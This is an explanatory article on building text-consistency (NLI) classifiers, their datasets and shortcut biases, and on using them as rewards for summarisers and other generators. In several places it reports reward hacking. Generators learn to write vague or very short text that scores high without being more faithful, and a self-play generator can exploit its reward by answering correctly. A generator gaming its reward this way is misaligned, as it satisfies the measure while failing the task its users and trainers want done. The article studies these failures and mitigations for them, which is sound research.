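# Training text-consistency classifiers and using them as reward models for text generators

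## What a consistency classifier is and how it can act as a reward

A text-consistency classifier is a model that estimates whether one piece of text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers first built these classifiers as general-purpose components for search, question-answering and translation software. They now also use them to train text generators. The generator writes something, the classifier scores its consistency with a source text, and training makes high-scoring text more likely.

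An invented news item, short enough to check by eye, will serve as the source.

Harwick council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge to cars from 1 March, because engineers had found cracks in two of its supports. Pedestrians and cyclists may still cross. The council expects the repairs to take until autumn.

Here are four candidate summaries of it:

- A: Harwick will close the Mill Street bridge to cars from 1 March because of cracks in its supports.
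- B: Harwick council held a vote.
- C: Harwick will close the Mill Street bridge, built in 1931, to cars from 1 March.
- D: Harwick council voted to keep the Mill Street bridge open to cars.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling a hypothesis as entailment, neutral or contradiction with respect to a premise. Here the premise is the news item, which is taken as given, and each summary is a hypothesis to check against it. A and B are labeled entailment because the premise supports everything in them, although B contains almost no information. C is neutral because the item doesn't mention when the bridge was built. D is a contradiction because the premise rules it out.

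Entailment here is looser than logical proof. The working definition comes from a 2005 contest held by PASCAL, a European research network. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) defines a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it from the text, using ordinary background knowledge. In one example from the contest, the text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as true, although he could in theory have died of his wounds a year later. But the text had to support the whole hypothesis, which is why a single unsupported date is enough to make C neutral.

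Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, put the three labels in plainer words. They showed people the caption of a photo and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave the examples of animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets sitting on a couch. The third example contradicts the original caption only if both describe the same photo. Without this kind of assumption, a statement that a boat sank in the Pacific does not contradict a statement that a boat sank in the Atlantic, because there may have been two boats. This is mostly not a problem for summaries, since readers take a summary to be about its document.

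### Faithfulness, factuality, self-consistency and usefulness

Faithfulness is agreement with the source text, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is agreement with the world or, in practice, with evidence that someone has looked up. Self-consistency is agreement of a text with itself, and usefulness depends on what a reader needs. The reader in the table is a driver. In every row except the last, the news item is assumed to be correct and the bridge to date from 1931. Summary E is new: "The council voted 8 to 3 to close the Mill Street bridge to cars from 1 March. Four councillors voted against."

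| Summary | Faithful | True | Agrees with itself | Useful to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes |
| D | no | no | yes | no |
| E | no | no | no | yes |
| A, if the newspaper misprinted 1 May as 1 March | yes | no | yes | no |

A wholly true text cannot contradict itself, and a faithful text contradicts itself only when its source does, which is rare. All other combinations of these properties can easily occur. A classifier that compares a summary with the news item measures the first column but cannot measure the second or fourth. It can measure the third if it takes one sentence of the summary as the premise and another as the hypothesis.

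How much the difference between faithfulness and truth matters depends on the premise. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. For the systems studied, a neutral label was therefore a good sign that a claim was false.

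In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for question answering. They gave an NLI model the short reference answer from a quiz-like dataset as the premise and a language model's answer as the hypothesis. By their counts, the NLI model flagged 863 of 900 answers as unsupported, but a human annotator who could look facts up judged 468 of those 863 to be correct. A reference answer of a few words supports almost nothing beyond itself, so any true elaboration looks like an error. Newer generators probably also add more correct information than older ones did. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had already found that pretrained models had the highest share of correct additions.

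Terms for consistency are used in different ways. "Hallucination" once meant disagreement with a source, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the word came to cover any factual error. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes the two meanings and points out that text can agree with what a model was given and still be false, for instance because the information is out of date. Some authors also use "faithfulness" for whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal processing, as *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes. That is a separate property, and a classifier whose only input is text cannot determine it.

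### From a score to a reward

For each pair, a three-label classifier outputs three probabilities that sum to one. For summary C they might be 0.12 for entailment, 0.85 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction. Some classifiers merge the last two labels into "not supported" and output a single number. C and D may then receive the same score, although D is much worse for the driver. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026), which scores answers against retrieved documents, keeps the three probabilities and penalizes contradiction severely. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) looks only for contradictions. An answer receives a reward of 1 if a checking model finds none in the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, C would receive the same reward as A unless the evidence gave another year for the bridge.

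A generator is a language model that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from the preceding text. These probabilities are called its policy. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several outputs for a prompt, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the generator so that outputs with high rewards become more probable and the rest less probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The generator learns only from the scores of its own attempts and is never shown a correct summary.

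Suppose the reward is the entailment probability and the generator has just written A, B, C and D, which score 0.97, 0.99, 0.12 and 0.01. Training makes C and D rarer, as intended, but it also favours B slightly over A. If training continues long enough, the generator will produce vague statements such as "the council held a vote". This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up while the thing it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires the true reward to fall. Real training runs resemble this example. In one run from *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the faithfulness score rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while answers shrank from 74 words to 14.

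### Why use a classifier at all

The main argument is that judging a text is easier than writing one. A reader can reject D just by finding the sentence about the vote, but to write A, the same reader has to pick out what matters and phrase it without making a mistake.

It is less obvious that this should help in training. A reward model cannot contain more information than the labelled data behind it, yet training a generator with a reward model tends to work better in practice than training it directly on those data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same result under idealised conditions, and tests several explanations for the practical difference with summarisation experiments. The explanation with the least evidence against it was that a good reward model is simpler than a good generator. On this account, the data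 are sufficient to learn the reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches only among generators that this simple reward model rates highly. The paper presents this only as a hypothesis that survived its tests.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar order in how models learn facts. They trained models from four open families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models could tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right one. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer while still accepting the old one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects using an unaided language model to judge long answers because it may itself hallucinate. A consistency classifier's task is easier than judging from memory because its input includes the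 premise, so the task is mostly comparison.

A classifier also doesn't need a reference answer. Older automatic measures, such as ROUGE, count the words that a summary shares with one written by a person, so every training document needs a human-written summary. They are also poor at catching errors, because a summary that changes "close" to "keep open" still matches most of the reference's words. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment by the source correlated better with human judgments of faithfulness than ROUGE did.

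The last attraction is that one classifier can be reused for many tasks. The organisers of the 2005 contest drew their pairs from seven applications, including question answering and translation, because they expected one inference component to serve them all. For example, "What does Peugeot manufacture?" becomes an NLI problem if a proposed answer is rewritten as a statement and the classifier checks whether a news text supports it. The expectation has held up fairly well. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) rewarded summaries using a classifier that others had trained on general NLI data, without changing it.

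Most of the later technical work tries to contain one difficulty with this approach. The classifier learns from one collection of texts but is then applied to another, which the generator produces while being rewarded for high scores. The pairs that Bowman and colleagues collected had premises of about 14 words and hypotheses of about 8, written by people with no interest in fooling a classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 2 in 100 unsupported summaries on its test set. That may be good enough for screening a batch of summaries once. But a training run samples hundreds of thousands of summaries, rewards the wrongly accepted ones in full, and so leads the generator to produce more like them. After enough rounds, the classifier's rare mistake can become the generator's usual output. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as optimisation driving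 a model towards regions where the reward extrapolates poorly. Test accuracy is measured on texts that nobody chose for their scores, so it may not hold during training, which favours texts that score well.

### How the idea developed

The 2005 contest was small, with 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, each labelled true or false. Annotators disagreed on about a fifth of the original pairs, and the organisers removed these along with others that looked controversial. The systems scored between 50% and 60% accuracy, where guessing would have given 50%. A simple program that only counted overlapping words reached 56.8%, better than many systems with logical provers. *The third PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and Dagan, 2006) describes a pilot task that added a third label by separating contradictions from cases the text leaves unknown. By the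 fifth contest, the three-way version was a regular part of the main task.

Neural networks needed far more data than this. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues published a corpus of 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable collection had. A second large corpus, MultiNLI, followed in 2017. With these corpora, training a usable classifier became routine.

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, then used such a classifier, trained on both corpora, as a reward for summarisation. A year earlier, they had used entailment to correct a word-matching reward for video captions. For summarisation, the premise was the human-written reference summary of each news article, and each sentence of the generated summary was a hypothesis. The reward was the average entailment probability, multiplied by the length of the generated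 summary relative to the reference. They had already noticed the problem with summary B, that very short sentences score misleadingly high, and added the length factor to address it.

They had tried using the full article as the premise, but it worked less well, most likely because the classifier had never seen premises that long. They defended the substitute by arguing that the reference follows from the article, so anything that follows from the reference must too. This argument holds only if the reference is faithful. For XSum, a different dataset made from BBC articles, Roit and colleagues cite earlier annotation in which only 20% of references were entailed by their articles. The substitute also penalises correct statements that the reference leaves out. If A is the reference, then "Cyclists may still cross the bridge" is neutral, although the news item says exactly that.

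The entailment reward alone produced modest gains. The average entailment score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, but this is weak evidence of better summaries because training had been raising the same kind of classifier score. METEOR, which measures similarity to the reference, rose from 18.27 to 20.15. The share of four-word sequences absent from the article also rose slightly, from 8.8% to 10.3%, so the gains did not come from copying.

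By 2023 classifiers could handle whole articles, and Roit and colleagues scored summaries against the source, without using reference summaries in the reinforcement learning stage. Much of the work has since moved to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reward for the final answer alone leaves those steps unchecked. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that training with such a reward made unfaithful reasoning worse, even where the answers were correct. To check the steps, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for the factuality of each one, judged against evidence from sources such as Wikipedia. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises unsupported steps and reports fewer hallucinations with no loss of correct answers.

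Summarisation researchers still do not trust any single metric. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) score pairs of similar summaries with two low-compute metrics, one of them based on NLI, and train only on the pairs that both metrics rank the same way.

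## Collecting and labelling pairs of texts

Training a consistency classifier requires labelled pairs of texts, which can be produced in two ways. One is to choose the label first and have a person or a program write a hypothesis to fit it. The label is then fairly certain, but the hypothesis is artificial. The other is to take text that a generator wrote and label it afterwards, which gives realistic errors but less certain labels.

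### People writing hypotheses to order

For SNLI, a corpus built from photo captions, Bowman and colleagues chose each label before workers wrote the hypothesis. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, received captions as premises, without the photos. They wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, which kept the labels balanced. To check the labels, the researchers sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more annotators each. All five people, including the writer, agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and at least three agreed on 98%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 overall and 0.77 for contradiction. It was lowest, at 0.60, for neutral pairs, in which the hypothesis might be true.

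Photo captions describe visible scenes and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same procedure on ten kinds of text, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, and agreement was almost the same as for SNLI, with 58.2% of checked pairs unanimous. The training data includes five of the ten kinds, so that researchers can test classifiers on unfamiliar text. The neural model ESIM scored 72.3% on the familiar kinds and 72.1% on the others. But it scored only 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% when trained on SNLI itself. Captions are an unusual kind of text, but the size of the drop suggests that a classifier also learns the habits of the people who wrote its data.

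Premises in both corpora are usually single sentences, and even in MultiNLI they average 22 words. Annotators also wrote the false hypotheses deliberately, whereas a summariser's errors are accidental.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, asked annotators to write hypotheses that a current model would get wrong. Each annotator saw a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the annotator tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. In one pair that the model wrongly labelled as entailment, the passage contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons,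 and the hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat.

The resulting dataset, ANLI, has 162,865 training pairs and 3,200 pairs each for development and testing. Annotators needed an average of 3.4 tries and 199 seconds to produce a verified model error in the first round, and 6.4 tries and 284 seconds in the third. Agreement between annotators (kappa) fell slightly over the rounds, from 0.72 to 0.68. The training set also includes hypotheses that failed to fool the model, and nobody checked their labels.

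When the researchers replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same number of ANLI pairs, accuracy on ANLI's first-round development pairs rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and accuracy on SNLI barely changed. However, ANLI mostly contains the traps that people like to set, which may be quite different from a summariser's mistakes. Of the development pairs an expert examined, 38% of those from the first round depended on numbers, often dates and ages, and 58% across all rounds required outside facts or reasoning.

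### Corrupting true sentences by rule

A program can make labelled pairs at almost no cost per pair. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built a dataset called FactCC from news articles. Their program picks a sentence from an article, so the sentence is consistent with that article. Translating the sentence into another language and back gives a paraphrase that should still be consistent. To make an inconsistent version, the program swaps a name, number or pronoun, or adds or removes "not". Replacement names and numbers come from the same article, so a classifier cannot spot them just by checking whether they appear there. The researchers made 1,003,355 examples this way, about half of them inconsistent.

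No person labelled these examples, so there is no annotator agreement to report. For testing, the researchers wanted human labels on real summaries, but crowd workers agreed with each other too rarely. In one experiment, their agreement (kappa) was 0.16, rising to 0.25 when a model highlighted the relevant passages. The researchers therefore labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves.

The researchers kept 503 of these for testing. On them, a classifier trained on FactCC reached 74.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on consistent and inconsistent sentences. The classifier was based on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to such tasks. The same model trained on MultiNLI reached 51.5%, barely better than chance. The comparison may put MultiNLI at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers had removed its neutral pairs, so that classifier was not trained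 on any claims that were neither supported nor contradicted.

Rules only produce the errors that someone thought of. Most of the FactCC classifier's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to see but hard to write rules for. Some corruptions are too crude. One turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a classifier could reject without reading the article. Others leave the text consistent with the article. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from Falsesum, a related method that uses a trained model to make the edits. Falsesum changed the description of a fire truck from "nearly swallowed by sinkhole" to "nearly swallowed by water" and labelled the result inconsistent, although the article called the sinkhole water-logged.

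### Labelling what generators really wrote

Gekhman and colleagues collected errors that summarisers actually made instead of creating artificial ones. They trained five summarisers of different sizes, had each summarise the same news articles, and used FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This gave 1.38 million labelled pairs without any human-written summaries of those articles. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest summariser's summaries inconsistent, but only 14% of the largest one's, so the dataset contains both crude and subtle errors.

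Experts checked 100 of the pairs and agreed with 89 of the labels. They found that 10 of the 50 summaries labelled consistent were inconsistent, but only 1 of the 50 labelled inconsistent was consistent. Fifty examples are a small sample, but at that rate about 180,000 of the 908,000 "consistent" labels in the full dataset would be wrong. Wrong "consistent" labels are the more harmful kind for a future reward model, because reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce inconsistent text that the classifier wrongly labels consistent.

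Adding the new pairs to ANLI still raised the ROC-AUC of an 11-billion-parameter classifier from 82.7 to 87.8, above the 84.9 of the much larger model that had supplied the labels. ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one, multiplied here by 100. The researchers then compared methods using 100,000 examples from each, all based on articles from one news source, and tested the classifiers on articles from another. Training on ANLI alone gave 85.0, TrueTeacher data alone 85.7, and FactCC data alone only 65.1. On articles from the first source, the FactCC classifier had done about as well as the ANLI one.

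A further experiment tested the effects of realistic text and accurate labels separately. A classifier trained on Falsesum's corrupted summaries together with ANLI scored 80.8, which rose to 85.3 when FLAN-PaLM relabelled the same summaries. Training on real summaries gave 85.5 when their labels were deliberately made about as inaccurate as Falsesum's, and 86.4 with FLAN-PaLM's labels. Realistic text or accurate labels alone therefore brought most of the gain.

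For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six language models each respond to 2,965 prompts, which asked them to answer questions from retrieved passages, summarise news, or describe businesses from structured data. Annotators with degrees in subjects such as English or communications, paid $25 an hour, marked every span of text that the source contradicted or did not support. They found 14,289 such spans, and 43.1% of the 17,790 responses contained at least one. Two annotators read each response, and a third reviewed it if the first two differed considerably. The pairs agreed on 91.8% of responses but on only 78.8% of spans.

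Many of the errors in RAGTruth are subtler than a swapped name. One source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy but puts the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The response gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. Unsupported additions were much more common than conflicts with the source, especially in question answering. The main limitation is that a classifier trained on RAGTruth gets few examples of the mistakes that a strong generator makes. Only about a tenth of the faulty responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the rest came from weaker open models of 2023.

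| Dataset | Size | Who or what writes the hypothesis | Who or what supplies the label | Evidence on label quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 570,152 pairs | annotators | the writer | all five annotators agree on 58.3% of checked pairs |
| MultiNLI | about 433,000 pairs | annotators | the writer | all five annotators agree on 58.2% of checked pairs |
| ANLI | 169,265 pairs | annotators trying to fool a model | the writer, with checks on successful attempts | kappa 0.68 to 0.72 |
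| FactCC | 1,003,355 pairs | a program | the rule that made the change | none for the training pairs |
| TrueTeacher | 1.38 million pairs | five summarisers | a 540-billion-parameter model | experts agree with 89 of 100 labels |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses | six language models | two annotators | 91.8% agreement on responses, 78.8% on spans |

### Training a generator to make harder errors

A fixed set of errors stops being useful for training once the classifier catches nearly all of them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also trains the model that writes the errors. It uses the same small language model as both detector and generator. The detector first learns from RAGTruth. The generator receives a question, reference passages and instructions to write a plausible answer that contradicts the passages or adds something they do not support.

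The detector classifies each answer ten times, with some randomness, and the researchers record the share *a* of correct classifications. The generator's reward is 1 − *a*, except that it is 0 when *a* is 0. If the detector is correct three times out of ten, for example, the reward is 0.7. The exception discourages errors that are too hard for the detector to learn from. The researchers train the generator on this reward, freeze it, use its answers to train the detector, and then repeat the process.

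The researchers keep the answers that earn a positive reward and automatically label them as hallucinations in the detector's training data, so the method depends on those labels being right. The generator can exploit this by answering correctly, since the detector usually won't flag a correct answer as a hallucination. To prevent this, the researchers reward an answer only if it doesn't contain the known correct answer or if it names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages. Refusals and evasive answers receive a penalty of 1.

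For the faithful half of the data, the researchers have the untrained base model answer using only the passages, then filter its answers by checking them against the known correct ones. They do not use the known answers directly, because these are only a few words long and do not look like model output.

When the researchers removed the two tests, all 500 sampled answers earned a reward, and none of the ten they inspected was a hallucination. With all the safeguards, 91 of 500 earned a reward, and nine of the ten they inspected were hallucinations.

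Detection improved by a few points. Results on RAGTruth are given as F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. One round raised the F1 of a detector that answers directly from 78.9 to 80.5, and three rounds raised that of a detector that reasons in writing first from 70.1 to 74.3. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 test sets, two rounds raised the average from 82.5 to 84.4. When the generator stayed fixed, the detector reached 83.3 after one round but fell to 73.6 after the second, so the second round helped only when the generator's errors changed too.

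The two tests also miss some errors. A response that includes the correct answer and mentions no new names, but gets another detail wrong, gets no reward, so the detector probably trains on few errors of this kind. Labelling new outputs while the final text generator trains can also keep the data current.

### Shortcuts in the data

Even when the labels are correct, a classifier can learn to rely on clues in one text instead of comparing the two. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI and between 52% and 54% on MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label gives only 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI, so the hypotheses contain clues to their labels.

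The clues, called annotation artefacts, came from the workers' habits. Workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by replacing specific words with general ones such as "animal" or "outdoors". They made neutral ones by adding a reason or purpose, and contradictions by using words such as "nobody" and "never". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their sample hypotheses about animals outdoors and puppies chasing a stick follow the same patterns. Length was also a clue, as about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed.

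Full NLI models seem to have used these clues. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and 72.7% on the others. If used to provide rewards, such a model would give certain wordings higher scores regardless of the source text.

Deleting the easy pairs does not solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such features across the labels. ANLI's collection method helps somewhat. Nie and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 71.4% on SNLI but only 42.8% on ANLI's third round. A model given the premise too scored 44.4% on that round, so adding the premise hardly improved the score.

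McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked at a shortcut that does use the premise. They suspected that classifiers accept a hypothesis if it is built from the premise's words, and made a test set called HANS in which this often fails. It covers three forms of the shortcut, which these invented examples illustrate:

- Lexical overlap: "The mayor was praised by the engineer" does not entail "The mayor praised the engineer".
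- Subsequence, where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise: "The engineer beside the mayor resigned" does not entail "The mayor resigned".
- Constituent, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise: "If the bridge closed, the shops suffered" does not entail "The bridge closed".

BERT and other models trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a small version of BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS, where guessing gives about 50%. The model scored 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed pairs with lexical overlap, so it wrongly labelled about nine in ten of them as entailed. The training data partly explain this. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses, and MultiNLI shows a similar pattern. A classifier that labels every such hypothesis as entailed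 is therefore almost always right about them during training. This shortcut matters a great deal for a reward model because summaries often reuse their source's words.

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. UNMASK searches for such shortcuts automatically and trains the classifier to rely on them less. It raised accuracy on the same overlap pairs to 54.3%, although this figure varied widely between training runs, and it lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about one point. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to pairs that a hypothesis-only model can solve. Removing this correction lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points, which shows that accuracy on an ordinary test set reveals little about shortcuts.

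These problems also affect newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned open LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. Its training method improved their HANS scores mainly on the non-entailed pairs, so ordinary fine-tuning had left errors there. The results are weak evidence about the strongest current models, which can judge pairs without such training.

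*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also do well when language models, rather than people, write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's pairs did better on other models' pairs than on SNLI, perhaps because the models phrase hypotheses in similar ways.

Filtering can make labels harder to guess from word overlap if it is strict enough. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that uses only word overlap scored 57.0% F1 on the unfiltered data, 54.1% on the normal filtered set and 39.7% on the hard set.

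### Choosing labels, units and coverage

Using two labels instead of three means grouping neutral pairs with either entailments or contradictions. If the aim is faithfulness, they belong with the contradictions, because the source doesn't support the second text in either case. Bowman and colleagues merged them this way for their two-way tests. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, a 2025 paper that tests a Llama-2 classifier on HANS, also counts neutral and contradiction predictions together as non-entailment. After merging, about two thirds of a balanced three-label dataset is negative, so a classifier that always answers "not supported" is right 66% of the time on SNLI. If the aim is only to catch contradictions, neutral pairs belong with the entailments.

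Leaving out neutral pairs is a poor choice for summaries and retrieved documents, where RAGTruth found that additions were the more common error. Collecting three labels and merging them later is safer, because nobody can recover a distinction that the annotators didn't record. RAGTruth recorded even more detail by tagging unsupported statements that might be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the source does not name. It counted these statements as hallucinations, but the tag lets others treat them differently.

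The size of the labelled unit also affects which errors can be found and located. Kryściński and colleagues compare each summary sentence with the whole article, because a single sentence may draw on several parts of it. This misses errors that depend on two summary sentences together, such as events in the wrong order. Gekhman and colleagues label the whole summary, so one wrong date makes the whole summary inconsistent, and the label doesn't show where the error is. Labelling single claims makes errors easier to locate and check, but each claim must make sense alone. For example, "They may still cross" can't be checked until someone replaces "they" with "cyclists". For contradictions within a conversation, the premise is usually something the same speaker said earlier.

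Span labels carry the most information and can be converted into labels for sentences or whole responses. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on RAGTruth with and without a reward for finding the right spans. This reward raised F1 from 44.4 to 50.4 for locating spans, but only from 77.4 to 78.1 for whole responses. Marking spans may not be worth the effort if a project needs only one label per response.

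Negatives should range from easy to hard. A classifier can reject easy negatives without learning to compare the texts, but very hard negatives are more likely to be mislabelled. ANLI dealt with this by discarding pairs on which the checkers could not agree. Mixing outputs from weak and strong generators, as in TrueTeacher, is a simple way to get a range of difficulty.

A reward model also needs examples of the odd texts that a generator may produce in training, including very short, very long, copied and repetitive ones. Standard datasets cover these badly. In SNLI, most hypotheses that only reuse the premise's words are entailed, as are about half of the very short ones. FactCC's program adds noise by randomly repeating or deleting words, as in "Snow was was predicted", and leaves the label unchanged. This makes sense for screening clumsy summaries, but teaches the classifier to ignore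 repetition.

A copied sentence is faithful, as is a true sentence repeated five times, and neither should be labelled false for being dull. The dataset needs both consistent and inconsistent examples of each kind of text, so that length, copying or repetition does not predict the label. A separate part of the reward should penalise dullness.

### Four hypotheses for one sentence

The first sentence of the Harwick news item can serve as a premise: "Harwick council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge to cars from 1 March, because engineers had found cracks in two of its supports."

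| Hypothesis | Label | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of March, nobody may drive a car over the Mill Street bridge. | entailment | A classifier that treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction will reject it. |
| Engineers found the cracks in January. | neutral | A classifier that associates short hypotheses or familiar words with entailment will accept it. |
| Nobody voted to close the bridge. | contradiction (easy) | If the classifier still answers "contradiction" with the premise removed, it is relying on the wording of the hypothesis. |
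| Harwick council voted 7 to 4 on 1 March to close the Mill Street bridge to cars from Tuesday. | contradiction (hard) | A classifier that relies on word overlap will accept it. |

The last hypothesis uses only words from the premise but swaps the two dates. It counts as a contradiction because an ordinary reader takes Tuesday and 1 March to be different days. The training set should also include a version with the dates in the right places, labelled entailment. Because the two hypotheses contain exactly the same words, the classifier can tell them apart only by checking which date belongs to which event.

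## Training the classifier and measuring its accuracy

Most consistency classifiers begin as pretrained language models, which have learned much about words and grammar from large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on labelled pairs, which adjusts its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining, and some good classifiers have used only tens of thousands of pairs.

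### One training step

In the hardest pair in the Harwick table, the hypothesis swaps the two dates, so the correct label is contradiction. The training program joins the premise and the hypothesis with a separator between them, then splits the combined sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes information between all the tokens, so it can compare what happened on Tuesday in the premise with what happened on Tuesday in the hypothesis.

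A final layer produces one raw score, *z*, for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the model leans towards entailment because the two texts share so many words:

| Label | Raw score *z* | *e* to the power *z* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
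| neutral | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| contradiction (correct) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |

The cross-entropy loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. Here it is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. Giving all three labels equal probability would produce a loss of 1.10, so the model does worse here than an uninformed guess. The loss falls towards zero as *p* approaches 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

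To reduce the loss, the program calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score. The slope equals the label's probability for an incorrect label and the probability minus 1 for the correct label. Here the slopes are 0.665, 0.090 and −0.755, so the program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the entailment score and raise the contradiction score. If the probability of contradiction later reaches 0.90, the loss on this pair will be 0.11. In practice, the program averages the slopes over a small batch of pairs before each adjustment.

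*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a complete method for training small two-label classifiers. It uses 35,000 training pairs, 21,000 from ANLI and the rest synthetic. For half of the synthetic pairs, GPT-4 took each fact in a claim and wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. It then wrote one document containing both sentences and others with one of them missing. GPT-4 also checked the incomplete documents, and the researchers discarded the 53% that still supported the claim. The other half uses real news articles with sentences removed. A check of 80 synthetic pairs found about 80% of the labels correct. Even so, removing the synthetic pairs lowered the best model's balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 59.9%.

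Training on the real articles last also produced better models than training on all the data together. This is probably because GPT-4's documents differ from real ones, and the last stage adapts the models to the kind of text they will be used on.

### Encoders, text-to-text models and reasoning models

The simplest classifier is an encoder, a model that reads text but does not generate it, with a classification layer on top. Two of the MiniCheck models have this form, with 355 million weights each. Vectara, a search software company, has long used its own detector, HHEM, which also treats the task as NLI. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that HHEM has supplied the scores for the company's hallucination leaderboard since 2023, and that the limitations of current detectors led them to start a second evaluation project.

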